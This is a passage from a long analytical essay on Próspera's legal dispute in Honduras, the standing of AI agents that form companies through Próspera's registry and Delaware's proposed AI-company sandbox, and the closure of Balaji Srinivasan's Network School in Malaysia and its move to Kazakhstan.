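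The people of Crawfish Rock, a small English-speaking Black community beside the zone, did not sign any of these contracts. Villagers have complained that nobody properly consulted them before Próspera arrived, and some fear losing their land. The ZEDE law allowed zones in sparsely populated areas without a local vote and let the state expropriate land for them. Próspera says it will not seek land this way, but villagers have to trust the company to keep its word, and they have no vote in its council unless they join the zone.

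Honduras Próspera maintains that neighbouring communities supported it in 2018 and 2019 and that it invested in them. Some villagers may well have welcomed the jobs. But support from some neighbours is not the same as a formal consultation, in which residents have full information and a chance to refuse before the government approves the zone. An independent consultation in 2017 would have cost little compared with the present dispute, and might have made the zone harder to challenge later.

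### How much arbitration protects a zone

Próspera's case is the clearest test so far of investor-state arbitration as a replacement for the foreign guarantor Romer proposed. Arbitration did not stop Congress from repealing the zone's law or the Supreme Court from annulling it, and the companies are still waiting for an award four years after filing their claim.

The arbitration claim may have protected the zone. In the October 2025 memorial, the company acknowledged that Honduras had stopped short of forcing it to close. A government facing a $1.63 billion claim has good reason not to add to the damage by sending in the police. It is impossible to tell how much the claim mattered, since closing the zone would also have eliminated jobs and angered the United States.

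If the companies win, ICSID members must enforce any monetary award, so the companies could pursue Honduran state assets in other countries. An order to restore the zone's legal powers would be much harder to enforce, because members are only required to enforce the monetary part of an award and no foreign court can make the Honduran Congress pass a law.

Arbitration also protects a narrow group. The claimants are three American companies. A Honduran who opened a restaurant in Próspera cannot sue Honduras under CAFTA-DR, nor can a Honduran employee who loses a job there. A payment to the developer might not help any of its tenants.

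This defence would be stronger if AI made a zone grow very fast. Compensation for lost profits rises with the profits, so a zone that had doubled in size several times could threaten its host with a very large claim. The host would be more hesitant to close the zone, but it would also have a reason to act early, before the possible claim became too large to pay.

### Data centres at Satuyé

Próspera also has land at Port Satuyé, near La Ceiba on the mainland, where the company decided to expand in 2018. Under the July agreement, it intends to promote energy, tourism, property, creative industries and data centres, among other sectors. Pineda objects that Satuyé is on Indigenous territory and that nobody consulted the people there. According to the editorial, the plans are likely to cause more conflict with the Garífuna, a people of mixed African and Indigenous Caribbean descent who live along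 the coast.

The Garífuna have good reason to be suspicious. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in two cases that Honduras had failed to protect Garífuna communities' land and had not consulted them properly. Those cases concerned other places and projects, so they don't prove that Próspera has violated anyone's rights at Satuyé, but they show that a promise from the Honduran government to consult people later gives little assurance by itself.

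Data centres would also add to local demand for electricity and perhaps water, which Pineda says are already limited. Honduras uses roughly two gigawatts of electricity at its peak, and its state power company loses around a third of its supply to theft and technical faults. A 200-megawatt data centre, the size of the first stage in Abu Dhabi, would raise the national peak by about 10 percent. A much smaller one would be easier to supply, or the developer could build its own power plant. The plan for Satuyé is so far little more than an invitation to investors, since neither Próspera nor the government appears to have announced a tenant, a size or an order for chips.

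### How much AI there is in Próspera

Próspera remains small. In 2024 its developers reported roughly 2,000 residents, a little over 200 registered companies and more than $100 million in total investment. Many of the residents were "e-residents", who can register a company in the zone without living there, so the number living on the island was much smaller.

Próspera has drawn most attention for its businesses in medicine, finance and property. Some clinics there offer experimental treatments, such as gene therapy meant to slow ageing, that would face long delays elsewhere. In July 2026 Honduras Próspera agreed to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA on biotechnology, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). Honduras Próspera has also bought luxury property, built apartments and planned an international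 financial centre.

AI has a much smaller presence in Próspera. Businesses there surely use AI models, as businesses do elsewhere, and the zone has opened a registry for AI agents. But there is no sign of a large data centre, a laboratory that trains leading models, or robots doing much of the work. Of the three roles a zone can play for AI, Próspera is closest to being a legal domicile. It could become a deployment site for AI medicine or drones, since its businesses can choose unusually permissive rules.

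The dispute makes Próspera more likely to attract small software companies than large data centres. A software company with five employees risks little by registering in Próspera, because it can move to Delaware or Dubai within weeks if Honduras closes the zone. The owner of a $500 million data centre could not move the building or its power supply, and would need to trust Honduran law for many years.

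## Legal standing for AI agents in Próspera and Delaware

An AI agent can draft and send a contract, but it has no legal personality, so the party to the contract has to be a person or a company. In 2026 Próspera offered AI agents access to its company registry. The same year, officials in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies have their legal home, proposed a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. A place can offer this without chips or robots, but it needs banks and courts elsewhere to accept the companies it creates.

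### Forming a company in Próspera

An agent can form a Próspera company from start to finish through a public API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* presents company formation as the first of several legal acts that agents will be able to perform. The zone also provides a connection that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, look up companies, read the documentation and draft applications.

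Suppose a designer in Lisbon wants an AI agent to sell typefaces through a Próspera company. Próspera describes its checks but doesn't say who fills each role, so the last column of the table below is based partly on ordinary company practice.

| Step | What the agent does | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Uses saved credentials to reach the registry | The account holder, here the designer |
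| Application | Drafts and submits the request | The designer, who gave the instructions |
| Checks | Supplies the details that Próspera asks for | The people whose identities Próspera checks and screens against sanctions lists, and the company's beneficial owners (those who ultimately own or control it) |
| Registry entry | Receives the company's document and number | The new company, with the designer as owner |
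| Business | Makes agreements in the company's name | The company, which pays its debts from its own assets |

The ownership check matters most to anyone who later wants to find the person responsible. An agent has no passport, and banks and regulators normally require a beneficial owner to be human. Próspera promises to apply the same framework to agents as to human clients and to keep an audit trail. If it does so strictly, every company will be traceable to a person, though that person may have done little more than lend a name. Outsiders may not learn who that person is, since in Próspera's own example a registry search returns only the company's name and the fact that it is active.

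Agents can already get ordinary American companies in much the same way. doola (2026), a company-formation service, launched an API through which an agent can order a US company for a customer anywhere in the world. A month earlier, Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) announced that agents could form companies and open bank accounts for them through the financial firm Meow. People still have to take part. Meow approves an application only after every company representative passes an identity check, and the main representative has to review and accept the agreements in a browser. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* describes an agent called Manfred whose developers say it formed a company without direct human help, though they still had to build it and set it to work.

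### Personality without personhood

Próspera says it offers agents "legal personality, not personhood". It uses "personality" to mean the standing to own entities, hold records and make agreements, and "personhood" to mean having rights as a person. Lawyers often use the two words interchangeably, so the distinction depends on Próspera's definitions.

Even "personality" is a generous description, because the agent acts only through a company, and the company has the legal capacity. The company would still own its money and owe its debts if the Lisbon designer deleted the agent, but the agent would be left with nothing if the designer closed the company. The agent is more like a clerk with access to the company's accounts than an owner.

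Some legal researchers want to give agents duties instead. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends making them "legal actors", required to obey the law even if they have no rights. An AI could then literally break an antitrust law, as a person can. But an agent with duties and no property could not pay damages, so its victims would still have to sue a person or a company.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

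Delaware's plan began with a 2025 resolution on a sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators waive some rules. The state's AI Commission was to draft a law by January 2026, according to Delaware News (2025). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a separate group to work out a structure. According to GovTech, she had told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company (LLC) because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules.

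The draft arrived in June 2026, five months late. In July, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented it to a wider audience. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software.

In Próspera, an AI agent files the papers for an ordinary company. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would instead create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose owner files the papers and appoints an agent to manage it. The AIC could own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful business except banking. The agent would have to record everything it does. If the AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to run the company and appoint another agent within 30 days.

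The draft lets only an AIC's owner start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. They also describe the owner as a person or an entity, but the sandbox accepts applications only from Delaware entities. An individual would first have to form an entity such as an LLC to own the AIC, which would put two companies between the individual and anyone the agent harms.

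The sandbox would also limit an AIC's customers. Read literally, the draft allows an AIC to test its business only on other entities, and its definition of "entity" leaves out individuals. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) gives the example of Luna, an agent that sets prices, orders stock and hires staff at a small San Francisco shop. A Delaware version of the shop would probably not qualify.

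A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part. Its members would include the Secretary of State (who would chair it), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint four more and the Secretary of State two. The committee could exempt an applicant from a Delaware rule only if the agency that enforces the rule agreed. Tests could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they can switch off their agents. The Secretary of State or a deputy could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve.

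### Who pays when an AIC does harm

Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, when the test ends, how to complain, and that the state does not endorse it. Disputes over its transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court. Consumer-protection and criminal law would still apply.

The draft makes it easier to win lawsuits that depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. It presumes that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. An AIC whose agent is built on a leading AI model would be presumed to know a great deal, because such models have learned from much of what people have published.

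The law on contracts is less settled. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, points out that the AIC's duties to hold capital, keep logs and disclose its status do not determine whether a particular contract should bind it. If a fraudster tricks the agent into buying worthless stock, a judge would have to apply the ordinary law on when an employee or other representative can commit a company.

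When the AIC loses a case, it pays from its own assets. The owner's other property is at risk only if the AIC was not "adequately capitalized" at the time, if the owner used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if the owner let it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

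The owner's protection may be weaker than Baker and the drafters think. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. Suppose it is $500,000, and an AIC with that much cash and no debts causes $5 million of damage to a supplier's systems. Under the clause that protects the owner, the supplier could recover only $500,000. But another clause requires the owner to keep adding money until the AIC's assets exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, it would make the owner add a little over $5 million, enough to pay the supplier in full.

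That was probably unintended. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that the sandbox's attraction for companies would be the liability shield. Legislators should settle this before they vote, because it determines whether the AIC is a safer version of the LLC or mainly a cheap way to take risks with other people's money.

### The authors' interests and the bill's status

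The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out an obvious conflict of interest in the Fortune commentary by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme, and Nay founded Norm Ai, which helped design it and leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. Norm Ai sells compliance software, so it could profit greatly if every AIC has to log and check its agent's behaviour. The first version of the commentary, published on 13 July, named Norm Ai in its headline. The next day's version did not, though the text still disclosed Nay's position and the company's role.

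Patibanda-Sanchez's conflict of interest concerns the state's income more than her own. Taxes and fees from companies provide over $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and she told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". The trial itself would add little, since even 10,000 AICs paying the proposed tax of $1,000 a year would bring in $10 million, or about 0.5 percent of what the state now collects from companies. Delaware would gain more by becoming the usual home for agent-run companies after the trial, which gives the officials who judge the trial a reason to want it to succeed.

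Outsiders would find it hard to check their judgment. Records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law, and applicants could not appeal the committee's decisions in court. The Chief Justice would help supervise the AICs while leading the court that hears appeals from the Court of Chancery. The committee would have to publish a final report but could leave out confidential details. Publishing a report of each serious incident, with trade secrets removed, would make the trial far more useful to other governments.

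In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programmes. The governor's office was reviewing the letter. By 19 November, according to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill, which must pass before any AIC can exist. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill includes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

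### How a legal form travels

Courts in many countries use the law of the place where a company was formed to decide whether it legally exists and whether its owners must pay its debts. Banks, land registries and licensing offices apply their own rules. Delaware companies meet these rules so easily that the state has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses and only about a million residents.

The draft is meant to give AICs the same reach. It applies Delaware law to an AIC's internal affairs and its owner's liability, and lets the committee make agreements with other states and countries so that AICs can operate there. But if an agent injures someone in California, a court there might apply California law to the injury.

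Small territories have long sold legal forms to foreigners. The British Virgin Islands passed a law for international companies in 1984 and now has several hundred thousand companies and fewer than 40,000 people. Liberia opened its shipping register to foreign owners in 1948. Together with Panama and the Marshall Islands, it now registers more than 40 percent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, though few of the owners live in those countries. Foreign ports admit the ships because they recognize these countries' registrations.

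In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted British and French beaches. Britain could not serve its lawsuit on the owner until a lawyer caught up with a sister ship in Singapore four months later. In 1969 governments agreed on a convention requiring the owners of large oil tankers to carry insurance. From 1982 European port authorities coordinated their inspections of foreign ships and detained unsafe ones. Liberia kept its register, but the countries that ships visited gained much more control over them.

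Agent-run companies could follow a similar path, with banks, payment networks and cloud providers in the role of ports. The comparison has limits, because a tanker must eventually enter a harbour, while an agent may be able to hold cryptocurrency and move to another cloud provider within hours. But an agent that pays wages, rents an office or sells to large companies will usually need a bank.

### A register that its host's court rejects

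Próspera is not a sovereign state like Liberia, and its companies cannot take their final appeals to judges in London, as companies in the British Virgin Islands can. Próspera says that authorities recognise its register, but Honduras's Supreme Court has declared the law behind the zone void from the start.

Suppose the Lisbon designer's company sues a customer in New York over an unpaid bill. The customer's lawyer could argue that the company is Honduran and never existed under Honduran law. The designer could respond that American courts have sometimes protected people who tried in good faith to form a company under a law that later proved invalid, and that a customer who has treated a business as a company may not be able to deny that it is one afterwards. But good faith is harder to claim for a company formed in 2026, two years after a widely reported ruling.

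The danger is greater if the company is the debtor. A court that refuses to recognise the company might hold the designer personally liable, which the designer formed the company to avoid. A victim might welcome that result, but would first have to pay lawyers to argue about Honduran constitutional law.

Most such companies will never reach a court, but a bank's compliance officer who reads about the ruling can refuse them an account without giving a reason. Some businesses will accept Próspera companies anyway, especially if they use cryptocurrency or get paid in advance. But a careful owner can avoid the problem by ordering a Delaware LLC through a similar API. Próspera's registry is therefore likely to matter more as a model for a better-recognised jurisdiction to copy than as a home for many companies.

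### Traceable companies, empty companies and bonds

Delaware's officials argue that agents are already doing business, and that registration at least gives people they harm someone to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, told its June meeting that no party is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a legal home in the United States, agents will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

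This is persuasive for an agent that nobody can trace, but its owner is unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial. A known business that uses an agent is already easy to sue. For that business, an AIC would add useful records and a minimum capital requirement, which an ordinary LLC does not have. But it would also protect the owner's other assets from some claims.

Critics fear that an owner could put a risky agent into a company with little money, take out the profits while things go well, and abandon the company after an accident. People have done this with ordinary companies for generations, but agents make it cheaper because they can form companies and run them with hardly any staff. Delaware's draft restricts withdrawals that would leave an AIC short of capital and requires a separate application for each new business idea. Próspera's ownership records would help a victim find the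 owner, but they would not make the owner liable for the company's debts.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a middle course with three levels of registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, like a vehicle's number plate. Standard registration would create a legal object with defined attributes and offer protections such as limited liability to encourage registration. Full registration would require a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay claims up to a fixed sum. It would also require a contract that both people and software can read and that sets out how to resolve disputes. Courts could still remove the owner's protection in cases of abuse.

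If the bond were $2 million, the supplier in the Delaware example could recover up to that amount from the guarantor even if the AIC had spent all its cash. Like the insurers of Próspera's clinics, the guarantor could charge more for a dangerous agent but would have little data for setting the price. A bond of that size would also cover little of the victims' losses in a $500 million accident. Werbach wants to hold the bond in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money automatically, but a person will usually still have to decide who was at fault.

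Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need and to sustain itself without government mandates. The history of tankers makes that doubtful, since their owners were required to carry insurance only after a convention made it compulsory. A careful business might buy a bond to reassure its customers, but the owner of a reckless agent has a strong incentive not to. Banks and cloud providers could push many of these owners to buy bonds by refusing to serve agents without one, wherever their companies are registered.

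## The network state and the closure of Network School

Balaji Srinivasan's theory of the network state depends on people being able to leave. If one government turns hostile, an online community with property in many countries can move its members to another country, much as a software company can move its registration from Próspera to Delaware. From 2024 Srinivasan tried out the early stages of the idea at Network School, a residential community for technology workers in a hotel in southern Malaysia. In July 2026 the local city council revoked the school's business licence, and the next day Srinivasan signed an agreement to open a campus in Kazakhstan.

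### From online community to recognised country

Most plans for new countries begin with land. Srinivasan's 2022 book begins with people who meet online and share a moral conviction that outsiders reject, such as the belief that sugar is bad. The Network State lists seven steps from there:

1. A founder starts an online community, which Srinivasan calls a startup society.
2. The members organise so that they can act together for their own benefit.
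3. They meet in person for longer and longer periods, and trade with each other in a cryptocurrency.
4. They pool money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole towns.
5. They link these places online, and members use a digital passport to open the doors.
6. They publish a census of their population, income and property on a blockchain.
7. They persuade at least one existing government to recognise them, then negotiate for more sovereignty.

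In the "On Network States" chapter of *The Network State*, Srinivasan compares the last step in forming a network state, diplomatic recognition, to a start-up's listing on the NASDAQ. He suggests that a society would begin to deserve recognition if it had 100,000 people, over $10 billion in yearly income and 10 million square metres of land.

The comparison is weak. An exchange earns fees from new listings and publishes its requirements, whereas a government that recognises a breakaway territory usually angers the country that claims it, and doesn't have to make a decision whatever a census shows. Somaliland broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has millions of people, an army and its own currency, but no member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did in December 2025.

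Srinivasan argues that such a society would be well governed because its members consent to its rules. They sign a "social smart contract", which gives the administrators limited power over their digital accounts. If a member misbehaves, the administrators might freeze a deposit or lock the member out of the society's buildings. In his view, the founder can be legitimate without elections because everyone chose to join and anyone can leave. He also argues that a government that treats people badly will lose them to a better one. In *The Network State*, a 2021 essay published by 1729, he described the result as "a polity that prizes exit above voice", meaning that it values the freedom to leave more than the right to vote or complain.

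Srinivasan accepts one limit to this argument. Ford's customers need no say in how Ford is run because they can buy another car, but Google is so hard to avoid that its users might reasonably want a say. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, takes this point further in *What do I think about network states?* (2022), a review of the book. Buterin treats network states as an attempt at an ideological successor to libertarianism. In a passage quoted in *How to keep things alive past their founders*, Buterin welcomes centralised control of small things but calls it "terrifying" in extremely large ones. Buterin argues that freedom to leave is not enough at that scale because of network effects. People whose friends, customers and employer are all in one place lose a great deal by leaving, even if nobody stops them.

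### Many AIs and robot police

Srinivasan expects many different AIs rather than one that dominates the world. The a16z Show's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025) contrasts a "monotheistic" view of AI, with a single all-powerful system, with a "polytheistic" one, in which different cultures shape different systems. According to the interviewer's summary in Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan expects AI to disrupt economies and societies massively but thinks an AI that nobody can switch off is unlikely for a long time. One of his reasons is that an AI would need many people or very agile robots to control the physical world.

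A world of many AIs would suit network states, since each community could have a system that reflects its own values. But *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, observes that AI systems are growing into ever larger data centres and that this is a bad sign for a decentralised future. A small community can adapt an existing model, which costs far less than training one, but it would still depend on the company that released the model and on the owner of the chips that run it.

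In a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026), Srinivasan argued that AI pushes companies towards a "trusted tribe" model and that physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones. If AI does make it harder to tell whether a stranger is honest or competent, a community that vets its members becomes more useful. But a university, a professional body or a large company can vet people too, without claiming to be a country.

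The book also proposes that a startup society leave crime to the surrounding country's police until a government recognises the society. Srinivasan expects that by then robot dogs, cameras and drones will do much of the policing in response to typed commands, so a network state could enforce its laws with few officers. Whoever held the system's cryptographic keys would control the force, and he describes those keys as a complement to an army or even a replacement for one. But soldiers could still carry the robots away or cut off their electricity, even if encryption stopped outsiders from giving the robots orders.

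### How the plan compares with the criteria for a state

International lawyers usually start from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American countries. It lists four criteria for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

| Criterion | Srinivasan's plan | Network School in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
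| Permanent population | Members in scattered clusters, who may belong to several network states | About 200 paying guests who were citizens of other countries |
| Defined territory | Property that members buy around the world | Hotel rooms and an office, under Malaysian law |
| Government | A founder and engineers who enforce rules through digital accounts | A company that could expel its guests |
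| Relations with other states | Recognition by at least one government | Dealings with officials as a foreign investor |

Under the convention, a state can exist politically before others recognise it. Srinivasan reverses the order, because his community would need recognition before it could make law for its own land. Territory is the hardest of the four criteria for the community to meet, since land that members buy stays under the law of the country around it. A community spread over twenty countries would need each country to give up its authority separately. Recognition by Kazakhstan, for example, would not give the community authority over its buildings in Malaysia.

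Some writers in the same movement doubt that these goals are worth pursuing. Hope and Ludlow (2025) devote a chapter of *Farewell to Westphalia* to whether blockchain-based communities need physical territory, diplomatic recognition or a national identity. A community without any of these would be less vulnerable to a hostile host government, but it would be more like an international club with shared funds than a country.

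### Life in the Forest City hotel

Network School opened in 2024 in Forest City, a development on man-made land in the state of Johor, across the water from Singapore. Chinese and Malaysian companies had planned to spend $100 billion there on a city for 700,000 people, but building stalled after China restricted investment abroad and the pandemic began. The empty towers gave Srinivasan cheap space close to a rich city.

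The first programme lasted 90 days, and Srinivasan extended it to a year in early 2025. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) reports that he put the first cohort at 128 people and that the school later had several hundred guests at a time. Mustaffa (2026), reporting from the site for The Straits Times in *Network School*, put the community at about 200 in July 2026.

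Members paid at least $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym, workshops and hackathons. A one-bedroom flat nearby rented for as little as RM1,100 (about $270), so they were paying mainly for services and company. One participant told Mustaffa that similar communities in Silicon Valley and the United Arab Emirates cost three to five times as much. Two hundred people paying $1,500 a month would bring in $3.6 million a year. Srinivasan's planned RM500 million (about $123 million) expansion would have cost 34 years of that income, so most of the money would have had to come from him or other investors.

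Members worked on laptops in the hotel lobby, practised pitches and discussed their technology projects. Many surely used AI, and some may have sold AI products, but there is no sign that Network School had a data centre or trained its own models. It was at most a small AI deployment site, and members could have done the same work anywhere with a good internet connection.

The school was secretive, although the project wanted the world's recognition. In October 2025 the journalist Sam Venis flew to Singapore for Srinivasan's annual Network State Conference, where the organisers expected more than 8,000 people. In *No Country for Tech Bros*, Venis (2026) writes that he asked to visit the school and was refused. When Mustaffa visited in July 2026, participants would speak only anonymously, reportedly because the school had threatened to expel anyone who talked to the press.

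### The July 2026 inquiry and closure

Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and bars Israeli passport holders without special permission from the Home Ministry. In mid-July 2026 an activist group, Malaysia Protest 4 Palestine, alleged online that Israelis had joined Network School. It cited, among other things, a 2025 promotional video with the Israeli content creator Nuseir Yassin. Yassin said in 2022 that he had once entered Malaysia on a Saint Kitts and Nevis passport. Mustaffa reports that entering on a second passport is not illegal.

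On 15 July the Immigration Department said it had investigated 266 people from 40 countries and their papers appeared to be in order. The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would immediately deport any Israeli citizen it found. Srinivasan dismissed the activists as people "screaming inconsistently" online for traffic. He put the RM500 million expansion on hold and asked to meet Anwar.

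By then many Malaysians were also discussing Srinivasan's book. In *Why are we welcoming 'Tech Zionists'?*, a column for the news site Malaysiakini, Tan (2026) accused Srinivasan of openly planning a prototype secessionist state and pointed out that he had called himself a "Tech Zionist" in a 2023 podcast. Network School had not declared independence, but people who worried about secession were relying on Srinivasan's own statement that communities like it should eventually seek sovereignty.

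On 21 July the Iskandar Puteri City Council, the local authority, revoked the school's business licence and ordered it to stop all activities the next day. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that the immigration inquiry had found no evidence of travel-document violations. The council instead acted on the grounds that the company had broken its licence conditions and was using premises licensed as an office for other activities. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said that the council had followed due process and considered the company's submissions. *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (AsiaOne, 2026) also quotes him as saying that no investor may be above "the sovereignty of the country's laws". He urged agencies to check the "narratives" that companies promote as well as their owners and funding.

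The licensing breach may well have been real, since an office licence is unlikely to cover a residential campus. But the political row almost certainly explains the timing, because the school had been operating for almost two years and the council acted within about a week of the accusations.

By the morning of 22 July, a temporary closure notice was on the main entrance and workers had removed or covered the signs, according to The Straits Times' *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed* (2026). CNA's *‘Hopes dashed’* (2026) reported that some members told reporters they were cutting short their stay and going home.

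Closing Network School took one special meeting of a Malaysian city council, whereas Honduras needed a vote in Congress and a Supreme Court ruling to void Próspera's legal basis, and that zone is still open. Forest City, where the school operated, is a special financial zone, but its privileges are mainly tax breaks for financial firms and wealthy families, and they gave the school no protection. The school had no charter and, as far as is known, no stability guarantee.

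American pressure did not reopen the campus either. Malaysia's foreign minister said the authorities had ordered one person with American and Israeli citizenship to leave, and the US State Department summoned the Malaysian ambassador to explain Malaysia's position on Israel. By August, the Malaysian crypto investor Jeff Yew was considering a "Malaysia first" technology campus on the site, according to The Business Times' *Crypto boss eyes second act for Malaysia’s US$100 billion Forest City* (2026).

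### The move to Kazakhstan

Srinivasan signed the memorandum with Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development on 22 July. It covers cooperation on AI, innovation, technology businesses and skills, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстанда Network School алғашқы кампусын ашу жоспарлануда* (2026). He promised "a haven for global techno-optimism", with faster visas and an easier way for companies to move their legal home there.

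The new branch opened on 4 September, 44 days after the Malaysian closure took effect. Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, attended the launch at Alem.ai, a government-backed AI centre in the capital, Astana. The branch plans courses, conferences, hackathons and programmes for families and whole company teams. It could eventually become a test site for communities that combine the digital economy with physical buildings.

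The Astana International Financial Centre also took part. Like Dubai's DIFC, it has its own common-law court, so companies that follow Srinivasan could get a more secure legal domicile than the hotel offered. This domicile would protect their contracts, but their staff would still need permission to live in Kazakhstan.

By October Srinivasan had a broader plan for communities in Kazakhstan with housing, training, jobs and blockchain technology. *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán* (Fernandez, 2026) connects this plan with the social network Farcaster. On 4 November Srinivasan met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who welcomed the launch of Network School's Kazakhstan branch and thanked him for investing in an AI film festival (Kemelova, 2026, *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*). None of these announcements mentions self-government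 or recognition as a state.

The dispute that closed the Malaysian campus is unlikely to recur, because Kazakhstan has had diplomatic relations with Israel since 1992. But a memorandum of this kind is usually not binding, and the school now depends heavily on the goodwill of one president and his ministers, which it could lose in a different dispute as quickly as it lost official support in Johor.

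### If the community had owned a lot of AI

Network School moved quickly because it had little to move. The table below estimates how a richer community would fare if its host gave it a few days' notice.

| What the community has | Time needed to move | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat groups, code and records | Minutes to hours | Usually none |
| A copy of an AI model | Hours | The model owner's, if the licence restricts copying |
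| AI agents on rented servers abroad | None | The cloud company's continued service |
| Members | Days to months | Entry and residence permits from the next host |
| Advanced chips | Months | Customs clearance and, for many countries, an American export licence |
| A data centre and its power supply | Years, since it would have to build new ones | New land, building and grid permits |

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second could copy abroad in a little over two hours. A community that kept its computing in several countries from the start could therefore lose its campus without interrupting its AI work. Meanwhile, its AI agents could draft applications to dozens of governments.

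AI could also have helped earlier by comparing the school's licence with what it was doing in the hotel, though a careful local lawyer could have done the same. Sharing some of the school's benefits would have been more valuable. Farlina Said, of the Institute of Strategic and International Studies Malaysia, told Mustaffa there may be tension because the school contributed little to the country's technology and talent. Free computing for Johor's universities, or places for Malaysian students, might have won the school some local defenders.

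Even advanced AI would not have let the community issue its own visas or legally keep the hotel open. The community could have ordered robots to block the entrance, but that would have turned a licensing dispute into a confrontation with the police, and probably the army. AI also could not have made tolerating Israeli guests a popular policy for a Malaysian government.

A large data centre in Johor would have given the state more to lose, but officials could have closed the school and left the data centre running. If they had threatened to close both, the data centre's owner would have had much more reason to give in than someone renting hotel rooms. Mobility and bargaining power are hard to combine because the assets a host most wants to keep are usually hard to move.

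### Relocation as a defence

Srinivasan's supporters can say that the theory worked. He had a new agreement within a day of the council's decision and a new branch within seven weeks, while investors in Próspera have been before a tribunal for four years. No single government can shut the movement down, so it can survive losing some disputes, and Kazakhstan's quick welcome suggests that governments do compete for such communities.

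The defence worked better for the organisation than for its members. Srinivasan kept the name, the online network and his own freedom to travel, but the members had to leave Malaysia. Americans can enter most countries easily, while people from poorer countries may wait months for a visa or never get one. Hotel staff and local suppliers could not move to Astana.

Leaving also did little to discipline the Malaysian government. Srinivasan put the RM500 million expansion on hold before the council met, and the council revoked the licence anyway. The threat of losing an investment works only if a government values it more than the votes or principles at stake. Johor may regret the decision if other investors stay away, but the officials who made it had little reason to fear that in July.

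The more serious problem is that the later steps of Srinivasan's plan require permanent sites. A community has to buy land and build towns before its census can support a case for recognition, and each purchase makes the next move more expensive. If it keeps moving to stay safe, it may never grow large enough to be recognized. It may do best to own modest properties in many friendly countries, so that losing one does little damage, but each country then has little reason to grant it special powers.

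In *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, an essay written two years after the review, Buterin anticipated much of the trouble. He observes that conservative countries often leave foreigners alone as long as they live quietly. Communities are more visible, he argues, and their continued presence implies official approval, which can cause political friction. He thinks the greatest risk to hosts is to their reputation and diplomatic relations, especially if a group presents itself as harmless and later does something else.

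Buterin recommends setting clear rules in advance and asking only for the powers a group needs. Communities of nomads mostly need visas, so a host could grant a fixed number of places to a group it has vetted. Such an agreement might have settled whether Network School could accept Israelis with second passports before anyone arrived. If Malaysia had refused, Srinivasan would have known to look elsewhere before filling a hotel. Buterin also suggests that members could leave together if a host becomes abusive, but he doesn't treat relocation as a substitute for an agreement.

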